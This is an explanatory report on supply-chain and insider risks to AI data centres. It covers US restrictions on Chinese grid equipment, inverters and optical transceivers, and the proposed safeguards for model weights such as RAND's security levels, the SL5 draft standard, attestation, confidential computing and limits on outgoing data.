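Open designs would help customers check software. Because Fleet Intelligence is open source, a customer can read the code to see what it collects and build its own copy. But the program runs on firmware and circuits that Nvidia keeps secret. Even if Nvidia published those too, the buyer would have to show that the chip it received matched the design, which is difficult because a modern AI processor has tens of billions of transistors. Nvidia would also be giving its most valuable secrets to a country where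 competitors are trying to replace it.

Independent inspectors could study the designs in confidence, as the reviewers in Banbury studied Huawei's code, but they might miss a shut-off that does nothing until it receives a secret command. Both sides would also have to trust the inspectors. Choosing them from a neutral country would not necessarily solve this, since the Swiss firm Crypto AG was secretly owned by the CIA and West German intelligence.

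A switch that lets the buyer turn off a function is easier to test, because the buyer can disable location reporting and watch the network to see whether the messages stop. This test would not rule out a second, undisclosed function. The switch would also make location reporting nearly useless for export control, because a smuggler would turn it off first. The United States wants a check that the owner cannot disable, which a Chinese buyer has good reason to reject. Building inspections, which the Chip Security Act would also allow, avoid this conflict but require the buyer to let inspectors in.

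Finally, the buyer can keep its chips off the internet, which doesn't depend on trusting Nvidia's promises. That blocks location reports and commands sent over the network, but makes the chips much less useful for serving customers. Foster's proposed licence could prevent this if chips had to renew it online. A Chinese company that expects such a rule has a reason to move to Chinese chips now, even if every processor Nvidia has sold it so far is free of backdoors.

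## Chinese parts and China-based staff in American data centres

Owners of American data centres buy parts from China, much as Chinese owners buy processors from Nvidia, and both have the same trouble checking what they get. Since 2025 consultants, journalists and officials have warned that China could use those parts to steal AI models or shut data centres down. The Trump administration has begun to restrict Chinese power equipment and has considered banning new Chinese optical transceivers. Microsoft let engineers in China help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems until a news organisation revealed the practice.

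### Gladstone's warning

The broadest warning came in April 2025 from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) said that AI data centres rely on Chinese manufacturers for key components, many of which China could compromise for surveillance or sabotage. Moving production to the United States would take years. The report did not treat this as a reason to stop building, but warned that the available precautions involved hard trade-offs.

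They spent a year interviewing more than 100 people and visiting data centres with former special forces soldiers. Interviews and visits can show what insiders fear and how easily a stranger could get through a door, but someone has to take a circuit board apart to learn whether it contains an implant.

The report's most alarming example is an attack costing as little as $20,000 that could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. The version TIME saw had the details redacted. Harris and Harris told TIME that officials and data centre operators had described two real incidents to them. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from a leading company's AI data centre. In the other, attackers targeted a component whose loss would have closed a similar data centre for months. TIME did not name the companies, component or attackers, and did not link either incident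 to a part altered before delivery.

The $20,000 attack would do so much damage because replacement parts take so long to arrive. Many critical components come mostly or only from China, and buyers wait years for some of them. An owner with a spare would recover much sooner, no matter who made the broken part.

A former OpenAI researcher separately claimed that there were holes in the company's security, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the claims "appear outdated". Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, agreed that American AI firms were outmatched, but he cited criminal gangs that had hacked Nvidia rather than tampered hardware. Harris and Harris say people in the White House have read the unredacted report, which would let officials judge its evidence better than the public can.

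### Transformers in Memphis

The evidence about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is firmer, but it shows only where some equipment came from. Popular Information's *Musk’s AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware* describes customs records of at least eight shipments of Chinese transformers to the xAI affiliate that manages its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The shipments totalled 1,069 packages and 2,218 tonnes. Some of the transformers could handle more than 10,000 kilovolt-amperes, enough for several thousand homes.

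xAI did not respond to a request for comment. It had publicised its purchases from a South Korean transformer maker, Hyosung Hico, but not these. Customs records identify the importer and the goods, so xAI would find it hard to dispute where the transformers came from. They contain nothing about tampering.

The article relies on Gladstone, which wrote that "back-door electronics are known to have been installed in Chinese-made transformers". The sentence does not identify the transformers or who examined them. The best-known suspected case is a Chinese transformer that American authorities seized in 2019 on its way to a substation in Colorado. The reasons for the seizure are still classified, so outsiders do not know whether the authorities found anything. A 2021 report by the Director of National Intelligence assessed what could happen, calling Chinese transformers in the grid "a cyber vulnerability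 risk".

A basic transformer is an iron core with copper windings in a tank of oil, and it works without a computer. A remote-controlled backdoor would need electronics, such as the sensors and controls that makers attach to large units. A worried owner could buy those electronics from another supplier and keep the transformer itself.

### Radios in inverters

Anthropic has also written that people periodically find backdoors in Chinese energy components. It may have been referring to a Reuters report from May 2025, which said that American experts had taken apart Chinese-made inverters and batteries and found communication devices, including cellular radios, that the product documents did not mention. An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current used by the grid.

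Reuters relied on two unnamed people and did not name the manufacturers or establish how many devices the experts had found. China's embassy in Washington objected that the critics were stretching the idea of national security and smearing China's achievements. As with the Supermicro chips, nobody has published a model number, so owners cannot check whether they have the same equipment.

The radios may have had an innocent purpose. Manufacturers often service inverters remotely, and one might have left a radio on a circuit board it uses in several products. The extra coil in the Moscow typewriter also raised the question of whether a part had an innocent purpose.

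An undocumented radio in an inverter is a serious fault in any case, because it can communicate with the outside world without using the owner's network. A firewall would not block its signals, and staff watching the network traffic, as the African Union's did, would not see them. Someone could perhaps use the radio to disrupt the power supply, but not to reach a model's weights unless the owner had also connected the inverter to the computers that hold them.

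On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made inverters to its Covered List, a register of equipment it bars from future sale on national security grounds. Axios' *Trump administration bans Chinese hardware with eye on AI race* (2026) calls inverters a key part of the infrastructure that powers AI data centres.

Three weeks later the FCC narrowed the listing. It now covers only inverters that can connect to the grid and that contain, or can accept, a component for remote communication, control or monitoring, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). The FCC had also narrowed its December 2025 ban on foreign drones. Within two weeks of that ban it exempted some models that the Pentagon considered safe, and it later removed toy drones, as Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* recounts.

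### The August order on grid equipment

On 26 August 2026 President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign equipment in the bulk-power system, the power stations and high-voltage lines that feed the grid. The order, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the growth of data centres and AI as one reason an attack would now do more harm.

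The order does not ban any particular product. It lets the Energy Secretary forbid Americans to buy, import, transfer or install foreign-produced equipment after deciding two things:

1. A company or person under a "Covered Foreign Entity" designed, made or supplied the equipment, or a critical component, software, maintenance or remote access that goes with it.
2. The transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage, unauthorised access, supply disruption or catastrophic harm, or some other unacceptable risk to national security or safety.

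Covered Foreign Entities include governments under an American arms embargo and companies within their jurisdiction. *New National Emergency Reaches Grid Equipment You Are Buying*, an analysis by the American law firm Stoel Rives, counts roughly two dozen such governments, including China and Russia. The department can also approve a risky purchase with conditions, or publish a list of suppliers it has cleared in advance.

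The order's equipment list includes large transformers, backup generators, batteries and the uninterruptible power supplies that keep machines running when the mains fail. Data centres use all of these, but it is unclear whether the order covers equipment inside them. The order excludes local distribution networks and lines below 69,000 volts, but lists uninterruptible power supplies without any such limit. Stoel Rives concludes that the text alone is not clear enough to answer the question.

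Another gap is that the order defines foreign-produced equipment as anything "not manufactured, produced, or assembled in the United States", so an American factory could apparently assemble Chinese components and sell the product despite the ban. Stoel Rives warns clients not to count on this, because the department may close the gap and the components themselves may need approval.

The order also covers equipment that is already installed. The department can require owners to identify, isolate, monitor, disconnect or remove it. Before ordering isolation or anything more drastic, the department has to consider the reliability of the supply and whether secure replacements exist.

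The department has 120 days, until 24 December 2026, to publish rules "as needed", and Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, expects it to use all of them. The rules may be modest. A similar order of May 2020 led to only one prohibition, issued that December. The prohibition applied to utilities supplying certain critical military sites, and the government revoked it four months later.

In September the department asked companies for advice. Ampyx Cyber's *EO 14421 RFI* (2026) sets out the department's questions about installed equipment. One asks which facts owners record about manufacturers, firmware versions and remote connections, and which they usually lack. Poor records had hampered the NSA at the Moscow embassy too. The department also asked about measures short of removing equipment, such as restricting access, replacing firmware or keeping spares.

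The order states that foreign equipment "might have digital backdoors" but gives no example. The omission is notable seven years after the Colorado seizure, although the government could have a finding that it wants to keep secret.

### Tracing the origin of software

Grid equipment manufacturers asked for clearer rules on software and digital products because the origin of these products can be hard to determine (Walton, 2026, *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid*). For example, a German company's controller might run code that Indian contractors wrote around a free library with Chinese contributors. Trump's emergency order on foreign-made grid equipment covers critical software developed or supplied by people under a covered government's jurisdiction, and its text sets no minimum for how much of the software must come from them.

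Knowing who wrote a program does not establish what the program does, either. Britain's reviewers had that trouble with Huawei's code.

Trabish (2026) reported in *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* that power companies and other interested parties supported the order's aim but wanted restrictions based on a product's function and capability instead of geography. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Trump Foreign Equipment Order Perplexes Power Cos* thought complying could make projects slower and more expensive.

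These companies would bear the cost of a broad rule, so they have an interest in a narrow one. But the FCC had already accepted much the same argument when it exempted inverters that cannot communicate. A rule based on function requires regulators to know what a device can do, and an undocumented radio would not appear in the papers they read. A rule based on the manufacturer's nationality would at least not depend on those papers.

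### The proposed ban on transceivers

Transceivers handle data, so officials worry about spying as well as sabotage. In August 2026 Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese models, to stop Chinese firms from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting service in data centres. The story, which Aaj News carried as *Trump administration plans ban on Chinese AI data center devices* (2026), relied on four unnamed people, who stressed that the FCC might change or shelve the plan. In *Trump’s China crackdown could target AI data center gear*, Hendel and Desrochers (2026) cite three unnamed industry officials who confirmed the discussions. The two reports leave little doubt that officials were considering a ban, but Reuters did not describe any transceiver found to have a hidden function.

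The Chinese embassy told the United States to "stop smearing Chinese companies" and promised "all necessary measures" against any action that materially harmed China's interests. The ban would probably hit Innolight hardest. In June the Pentagon had put the company on its list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, a designation Innolight denied, according to Electronics360. The previous October, a senior Pentagon official had recommended listing both Innolight and its Chinese competitor Eoptolink, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

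In September the FCC finished stricter rules for approving communications equipment but left transceivers out of them, according to Kwon (2026), in *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*. The FCC could still ban them, and Arnold & Porter expects that any ban would come through the Covered List, to which the FCC can add products at any time.

Companies had been lobbying against a ban on Chinese data centre technology since August. Microsoft and other firms met White House officials to warn about supplies, according to *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Microsoft declined to comment, so the account of the meeting rests on unnamed sources. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a lobbying group, opposed a ban openly, writing to the FCC on 13 August. Its general counsel, John Miller, later said that a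 ban could almost halt data centre construction. Companies have already bought many of the AI chips they need, but the chips could sit idle without transceivers to connect them.

### Could anyone else make them?

Chinese companies made nearly two-thirds of the world's data centre transceivers in 2025 and took about 60% of the revenue, according to Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026). Innolight alone had about 27%. The American companies Coherent and Lumentum had about 17% and 6%. Another market research firm, Cignal AI (2026), puts Innolight's share at 34% of sales, but for the first quarter of 2026 and a somewhat broader category of products.

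If Chinese makers earn 60% of the revenue, other makers would have to multiply their sales by two and a half to fully replace Chinese supply. This is an upper estimate, because non-Chinese makers could divert modules from other countries to the United States, and a ban on new models would leave older ones on sale. Even so, Counterpoint thinks Western suppliers could not replace the volume of Innolight and Eoptolink within one to two years, and Cignal AI expects it to take longer. The main shortage would be of factories that can assemble and test the modules, since companies outside China already make most of the best lasers.

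Chinese transceivers contain a lot of American technology. Innolight and Eoptolink buy signal processors from Broadcom and Marvell, and lasers from Lumentum, Coherent and Japan's Mitsubishi Electric. They also use plants in Thailand to assemble many modules for American customers. Cignal AI asks whether a module would count as Chinese if Innolight sold it under its overseas brand, TeraHop, with American components and assembly in Malaysia. Suppliers could easily avoid a rule based on the place of manufacture by moving the last stage of production. Reuters' sources described a different approach, in which the FCC would ban all new foreign models and then exempt many non-Chinese suppliers.

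Both sides have commercial interests. Microsoft and its competitors want plentiful modules, and shares in Applied Optoelectronics, a small American maker, rose by 18% on news of the possible ban. Its first-quarter sales of these components were about 3% of Innolight's.

### What a transceiver could do

Cignal AI also rejects the security argument. It points out that a transceiver has no management connection of its own to the outside world, unlike Huawei's telecoms equipment, and cannot store or analyse the data passing through it. The switch or server it plugs into controls it. Many large cloud companies also encrypt the traffic on each link. If the equipment at each end encrypts data before the transceiver receives it, the transceiver handles only scrambled data.

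These are good reasons to think that transceivers would be a poor tool for stealing model weights, but they do not justify Cignal AI's conclusion that there is "no bona fide security risk". Even if many links are encrypted, others may not be, and an owner would need to know which of those carry weights. Encryption also cannot stop a module from failing, and the drafted ban was partly meant to prevent disruption.

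In October the investment bank Morgan Stanley told clients that the administration was considering banning only Chinese transceivers that carry 3.2 terabits a second. Two of Reuters' sources confirmed that the threshold was under discussion. Today's best transceivers carry 800 gigabits or 1.6 terabits a second. Morgan Stanley expects makers to increase production of 3.2-terabit transceivers in 2028 and data centres to install them widely in 2029.

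Such a rule would change almost nothing for two years, so it would leave in place any Chinese modules that officials believed were stealing data now. It makes more sense as a way to keep American dependence on Chinese modules from growing, because manufacturers outside China would have time to build factories. I-Connect007, a trade publication, expects pressure from Washington to push American data centres towards less dependence over the longer term anyway.

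A bill that lawmakers from both parties introduced in September would instead keep Chinese transceivers out of sensitive federal systems. These systems use far fewer modules than commercial data centres and hold more secrets than most of them. The House committee on China wants the FCC to go further, but as of 11 November the FCC had said nothing publicly about transceivers.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

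Unlike a part, which can do only what someone built into it or later loaded onto it, an engineer can look around a system and decide what to do next. In July 2025 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for almost a decade used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The department restricted who could handle its sensitive data, so the engineers explained what needed doing to Microsoft's "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances, who entered the commands.

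Many escorts had much less technical skill than the people they supervised. Some were veterans with little programming experience, and the job paid some of them little more than the minimum wage. One told ProPublica that the escorts trusted the engineers not to do anything malicious but could not really tell whether they did.

A clearance shows that the government trusts the escort, but it does not help the escort understand a script that someone else has written. Few people have both a clearance and the necessary skill, as Huawei's British evaluation centre also found.

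Microsoft replied that it followed the government's rules and that its foreign engineers had no direct access to customers' data or systems. The second statement was compatible with ProPublica's account, in which the escorts typed the commands, but a harmful command would do the same damage if an escort typed it. ProPublica did not report that any of the engineers had stolen or damaged anything.

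Within days Microsoft announced that its teams in China would no longer support the Pentagon's cloud services. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a review and in August announced an outside audit. In December 2025 the annual defence law made the change permanent. It bars anyone based in China, or in several other countries the United States considers hostile, from accessing the Pentagon's cloud systems.

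This was much quicker and cheaper than replacing hardware, because Microsoft already had engineers elsewhere. The law protects only the Pentagon, so an AI company that rents computers from a commercial cloud has to ask where the support staff work and write any limits into its contract. It should also ask who checks their commands, because an engineer in a friendly country can also be dishonest or under pressure.

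Doing the work in America does not remove the problem. xAI has sued a subcontracted technician who worked at its Memphis site, accusing him of taking unauthorised photographs inside the data centre and posting them online. Its lawyers suggested that he might be serving a foreign interest. In the passages that Popular Information quotes, they base this on his foreign ties and the number of photographs, and do not identify anyone he was working for.

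### When to ban and when to inspect

A buyer can refuse a supplier without proving that its equipment is compromised. A government could decline to buy Crypto AG's machines without knowing whether they were rigged, which Swiss testers failed to establish. The disadvantage of refusing depends on how easily the buyer can find a substitute, and the benefit depends on how much harm the part could do.

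| Source of risk | What could go wrong | Protection short of a ban | American restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without digital controls | It fails | Spare units | Energy Department rules due by 24 December 2026 |
| Inverter with a remote connection | Someone disturbs the power supply from outside | Removing or blocking the connection | FCC bars new foreign models that connect to the grid |
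| Optical transceiver | It interrupts traffic, or exposes data that is not encrypted | Encryption and spare modules | Ban under discussion in November 2026 |
| Support engineer abroad | The engineer copies or changes whatever the work gives access to | Skilled supervisors and records of every command | Ban on staff in China and some other countries, for Pentagon clouds only |

If sabotage could make a part fail but not leak data, the owner can prepare for it as for any other breakdown, by keeping spares. The spares should come from a different manufacturer, since a hidden fault in one unit may be in every unit from the same maker. Spares do not help against equipment or staff that can send data out, and one theft is enough to give a rival the model weights. That is a reason to be strictest about support staff and about equipment such as management controllers, whose flaws attackers have already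 exploited.

Inspection is also more useful against large-scale sabotage than against spying. If 5% of a data centre's transceivers contained a hidden shut-off and inspectors took apart 300 at random, the chance of picking none of the altered ones would be 0.95^300, or about one in five million. A spy might need only a few altered transceivers among millions, and a sample of 300 would almost certainly miss them. If the manufacturer had built the hidden function into every transceiver, any sample would include it, but inspectors would still have to recognise it.

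A ban can also create the shortage it is meant to prevent. The August order cites the danger of losing foreign supplies as one reason, but banning those supplies before other suppliers can replace them has the same effect on a data centre as a Chinese embargo. China could also retaliate. Cignal AI points to China's controls on rare earths, which could cut off transceiver makers everywhere from materials they need.

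Equipment already in use is another problem. Owners replace transceivers as they install faster networks, so a ban on new models would gradually remove the old ones. But transformers can last for decades, so a ban on new purchases would leave most existing ones in place. For transformers, the Energy Department's power to order monitoring or isolation may matter more than its power to stop purchases, because an owner can disconnect a suspicious controller without waiting years for a new transformer.

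A rule that covers only transceivers that run at 3.2 terabits per second or faster would not protect a company choosing parts for a data centre that opens in 2027. The company can encrypt its links and keep a second manufacturer's transceivers in stock without waiting for the FCC.

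## Protecting model weights on hardware that cannot be fully checked

If a data centre encrypts its links, its owner no longer has to trust the transceivers to keep data secret, but still has to trust the processors at each end, which decrypt the data to work on it. Other safeguards for model weights are limited in the same way, because each removes the need to trust some people or parts by relying on others. Since 2024 RAND and a task force that includes security staff from leading AI companies have tried to work out which combination of safeguards would protect weights from the most capable states.

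### RAND's five levels

In its 2024 report on securing weights, RAND defined five security levels by the attackers a system at each level should withstand. Its researchers interviewed about 30 experts, many from AI companies or government. The researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights and scored how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. They generally assigned each defence to the lowest level at which attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks.

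| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires of suppliers and hardware |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A check of a program's reputation before use |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | A review of suppliers' security |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Suppliers whose security matches the company's own |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in most of their standard operations | An audit of the source code in devices; confidential computing |
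| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | Hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable source; formal verification of key components |

RAND is less confident about SL5 than about the lower levels. It says a system at any of the first four levels can "likely" thwart the attackers it is designed to stop, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

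Supply-chain attacks matter more as a company blocks easier ways to steal the weights. At SL5 the weights are normally on a network with no outside connection, and guards supervise everyone who enters. But the company still needs processors, disks and cables from outside suppliers, and a hostile state may be able to compel or infiltrate the firms that make them.

The hardware's maker also matters more at the higher levels. From SL4 upwards, RAND does not trust software or general-purpose hardware with the most critical security tasks and calls for specialised hardware instead. This protects against hacked software but gives more power to whoever designs and makes the chips. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible supply-chain attacks were, so the case for treating them as the top concern is based more on this reasoning than on a record of known attacks.

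### A draft standard for the top level

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's top security level into requirements that a company could follow. It published its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people who are years ahead of public knowledge and can spend up to $1 billion over several years.

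The draft has 43 controls in ten families, and each control adds to an entry in NIST's general catalogue of security controls. It covers only measures that take a long time to prepare, because the task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Companies can change passwords and procedures in six months, but they cannot design a processor or build a shielded data hall in that time.

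The draft is mainly for a company whose models do much of its AI research, so the protected network has no connection to the internet. The network contains "Weight Enclaves", which hold the weights and the machines that need to read them. Each enclave must be in a single building and may run only code that the company has tested and signed. A site that serves the public over the internet, such as the planned campus in Abu Dhabi, could not meet these rules.

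A company buying accelerators has to write the security features it needs into the contract. It must discuss them with the chipmaker while the design can still change, because circuits cannot be added to a finished chip. Thiergart and colleagues warn that "influence over roadmaps cannot be gained retroactively". A small AI company may have little influence at any stage if the chipmaker can sell everything it makes to less demanding customers.

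The buildings must follow parts of the American construction-security rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, and wireless devices are forbidden. Racks that process weights also need 100 decibels of radio shielding, which cuts the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion.

Under the draft, a company's own chief security officer or site manager would accredit the building, whereas a government official accredits rooms used for secret intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether company accreditation would provide meaningful assurance. Huawei's British evaluation centre at least had a government-led oversight board.

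Each staff member would have one of five sensitivity levels, depending on their access. Only those at the highest level could enter the protected areas without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. The background checks are based on the American government's security clearance form, but use only sources a private company may lawfully consult. The company would repeat them every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private checks are good enough against the attacker they describe, and say companies may need the government's help.

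### Records, inspections and tamper protection

Under the draft, a company has to keep an inventory of its suppliers, rank them by importance and put its security requirements into subcontractors' contracts too. Records of origin can expose a counterfeit, or a supplier whose owner is in a rival state. But they are accurate only if each firm in the supply chain tells the truth, and a genuine part from the right factory may still contain an implant. The American government's Trusted Foundry programme vets chip factories, but private companies can use it only for government work.

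Before accepting a delivery of accelerators, the company would test a sample, checking, for instance, that the server cannot read the accelerator's protected memory and that the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware. These tests would show that the advertised protections work under the conditions tested, but they would not reveal a dormant backdoor. The company would also inspect critical hardware with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests before use and periodically afterwards.

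Tamper protection is meant to detect interference with a chip, and may erase the chip's secrets in response. It has to cover the computing cores and memory as well as the key storage, because the accelerator can calculate only with unencrypted weights. It helps against a thief or a dishonest technician, but only after the maker has fitted it.

For the period before that, the draft asks chipmakers to guard against tampering during design and manufacture. Otherwise, an attacker "can install hardware backdoors that bypass all other security mechanisms". The buyer can write this requirement into a contract but must rely mostly on the chipmaker and its factories to carry it out.

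### What a chip's signed report can prove

Attestation lets the owner of a model check a machine before sending the weights to it. The details vary between products, but it generally works like this:

1. At the factory, the maker gives each chip a unique secret key and keeps a record that lets others recognise the chip's signature.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that the maker signed its firmware. It then calculates a measurement, a short number that will almost certainly be different if anything in the firmware has changed.
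3. The model's owner sends the chip a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
4. The chip combines the random number with its measurements and signs the result with its secret key.
5. The owner checks the signature against the maker's records and compares the measurements with a list of approved versions.
6. If everything matches, the owner sends the weights, encrypted so that only this chip can read them.

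This is very useful against a dishonest data centre operator. An operator that has loaded altered firmware cannot simply claim to be running the approved version, because the chip's report will show a different measurement. The owner does not have to trust the server's operating system either. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to check one another in the same way before exchanging data.

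But the report describes the software that the chip started and some of its settings, not the circuits that produced the report. If the maker or its factory added a circuit that copies data, the firmware measurement would still match the approved value and the signature would still be valid. Adding a second chip to check the first would require the same trust in the second chip's maker.

The maker also controls what counts as genuine, because it creates or certifies the secret keys and signs the firmware. A government that could compel the maker might therefore obtain valid signatures for a harmful update. An owner could refuse any firmware it had not reviewed, but it would need the source code and proof that the code matched the installed version. British reviewers struggled to get that proof for Huawei's products.

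Even an honest chip maker can approve firmware with a serious flaw. Attestation would confirm that the chip is running the flawed version, and the company that owns the weights would learn of the danger only when somebody discovered the flaw. The company therefore has to keep updating its list of approved versions and stop sending weights to machines that are out of date.

### Keeping weights secret while a model runs

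Encryption protects stored weights well, but a processor normally has to decrypt them before using them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights in a part of the hardware that the machine's operator and operating system cannot read. The owner of the weights usually checks that this protection is on, through a process called attestation, before sending the decryption key.

In the draft standard, the accelerator itself protects the weights. They arrive encrypted, and the accelerator cuts off the server's access to its memory before decrypting them. It encrypts any results before restoring that access. A compromised server could therefore block data but could not read it.

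Commercial products do not yet provide all of this. Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate their memory and check code. The owner therefore has to trust the main processor's maker as well as Nvidia.

Nvidia and other commercial makers also do not design their confidential computing to resist physical attacks. That is reasonable for a cloud company that guards its own machines, but it is a serious gap for a model owner who does not trust the data centre's operator, because the operator's technicians can touch the machines every day.

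Existing products also lack a defence against what the draft calls "composition attacks", in which a compromised server asks an accelerator for a series of operations that are each permitted but together reveal a secret. One proposed defence, used in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend processors, is for the firmware to accept only approved sequences of operations. Another is to combine several operations into one program and check it as a whole. The second approach does not need the chipmaker's help, but it makes the AI company's software more complicated.

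In 2024, RAND's experts strongly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, but RAND considered it not yet ready for production use. The technology has improved since then, though Thiergart and colleagues still don't know whether accelerators that meet all their requirements will be available in time.

The draft requires accelerators to encrypt the data they send to one another. This protects the data from anyone who taps a cable and from a malicious switch or transceiver, but not from the chips at either end.

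For connections between buildings, the draft requires two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers. If one has a flaw or a backdoor, the other should still keep the data unreadable. This works only if the same attacker has not compromised both. Buying two brands is not enough if both use the same faulty chip or encryption library, so the buyer needs to know which chips and libraries each device contains.

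### Limiting how much can leave

The safeguards above try to keep an attacker from reading the weights. A limit on outgoing traffic instead makes a readable copy take too long to send out of the building. The African Union's staff missed stolen data among ordinary traffic, but a physical limit would slow a thief even if nobody noticed the theft.

Suppose that a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The minimum time needed to send them is their size divided by the speed of the connection:

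| Outgoing limit per second | Minimum time to send 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits | 27 minutes |
| 100 megabits | 1.9 days |
| 1 megabit | 185 days |
| 100 kilobits | 5 years |

At the lowest speed, the model would probably be obsolete before a thief had a full copy. But the same limit applies to the model's useful output. A model that writes 100 tokens (short pieces of text) a second sends about 400 bytes, or 3,200 bits, a second, so about 30 such streams would fill a 100-kilobit-per-second connection. Serving 10,000 users at once would take 32 megabits a second, and at that speed a thief could copy the whole model in less than six days.

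A limit is therefore much easier to apply to a small research group than to a popular chatbot. This may help explain why RAND's experts disagreed about it. Some thought it would be extremely useful and hardly affect legitimate work, while others expected it to be ineffective and do severe harm. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit around each Weight Enclave, but would let the company choose the speed, because the right speed depends on the size of the model and the threats the company is worried about. They suggest saving capacity by removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before sending them out.

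The limit would have a large effect on training, because companies increasingly want to train one model across several data centres, which means exchanging huge updates between them. Under the draft, any data above the limit has to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make such training infeasible, and ask for ideas on how to make it work. They are also unsure whether any long-distance connection could be made safe enough to replace the disks.

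A limit on outgoing data holds even if the accelerators are compromised, provided that all traffic has to pass through the device that enforces it. That device can be much simpler than an accelerator, so a trusted firm could make it and specialists would have a better chance of checking it thoroughly. The owner still has to make sure that data cannot leave another way, such as through a hidden radio, which is one reason for the shielding.

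The limit on outgoing data does not protect against every threat. An important research idea may fit in a short message, a malicious chip can spoil calculations without sending anything out, and somebody can still carry a disk out of the building.

### Two people for each sensitive action

Two-person control is meant to stop a single employee from copying the weights. The draft applies it to sensitive operations on the weights and the keys that protect them. For example, a company could divide a key so that each person holds only part of it. At least one of the two people would have to be a specially vetted custodian.

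The system can verify that two authorised people approved an action, but not that they acted independently or understood what they were approving. A second signature from someone like Microsoft's "digital escorts", who often could not judge the commands they entered, would add little protection. Some of RAND's experts wanted to reduce the number of people with access to weights to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical.

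### Proved software on unproved chips

A company can reduce its reliance on testers by proving mathematically that a program has certain properties. The proof covers every case within its stated limits, and a computer checks each step. Such proofs used to be so laborious to write that verifying seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years.

AI models can now write many of these proofs themselves, which makes the work much faster. For example, a proof might show that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

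Formal proofs would be valuable for the small programs that guard model weights, such as those that check signatures or control access to keys. But each proof covers only the property it states, so a program proved free of memory errors may still give a file to the wrong person.

A software proof also assumes that the processor executes instructions as specified. A chip with a backdoor or a manufacturing defect may not, in which case the proof would still be mathematically valid but would not describe what the machine did.

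RAND's SL5 therefore includes formal verification of key hardware components. Engineers can prove that a circuit design meets its specification, which would help find design flaws. They would still need evidence that the factory made that design and added nothing to it. British reviewers had a similar problem matching Huawei's source code to its installed software, but they could try to rebuild the software and compare the two, which is not possible with an advanced processor.

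### What governments and AI companies are doing now

NIST's draft on AI data centres, which Guo and Tomlinson published in July 2026, is narrower than the SL5 draft. It covers computing, storage, management and access, and leaves the building, power and cooling controls, supply chain and staff to a separate project. It mentions that states may put backdoors in servers, accelerators and network equipment, but its main hardware recommendations are confidential computing and a "root of trust", a component that checks the software a machine starts. The draft defines this component as "inherently trusted", so someone still has to establish that it is trustworthy.

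The public could comment on NIST's draft until 25 September 2026. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, by the American law firm Wiley, the draft treats security as a shared responsibility but focuses more on what operators should do. That makes sense if the operator is competent and honest, but a model owner who distrusts the operator needs evidence the owner can check independently.

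RAND is meanwhile working on a standard for Security Level 3 (SL3). The programme for a July 2026 workshop, published by NIST (2026), lists a talk on it by RAND's Jair Aguirre, as well as one on the SL5 draft. SL3 is meant to stop criminals and insiders, so a company could meet it and still be unprepared for a rival state's best operations. Meeting it would still be a large improvement for a careless company, since RAND's 2024 version of SL3 already involves securing the whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

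Outsiders can't easily judge how AI companies protect their weights now, partly because publishing the details could help an attacker. SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that the best current practices do not reach SL5. The task force expects companies to automate AI research before they reach SL5 unless they change course. In a talk called *Security*, one of its leaders said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops, although this would probably become rarer. RAND's SL2 already requires companies to keep weights only on servers.

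Some public commitments refer to RAND's security levels. *Safety Security Framework*, a policy for managing the risks of AI models, sets SL3 goals as the minimum and requires more for riskier models. Security officials from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 draft, which suggests that their companies take the problem seriously. But the task force notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft, and their contributions do not commit their companies to meeting the standard.

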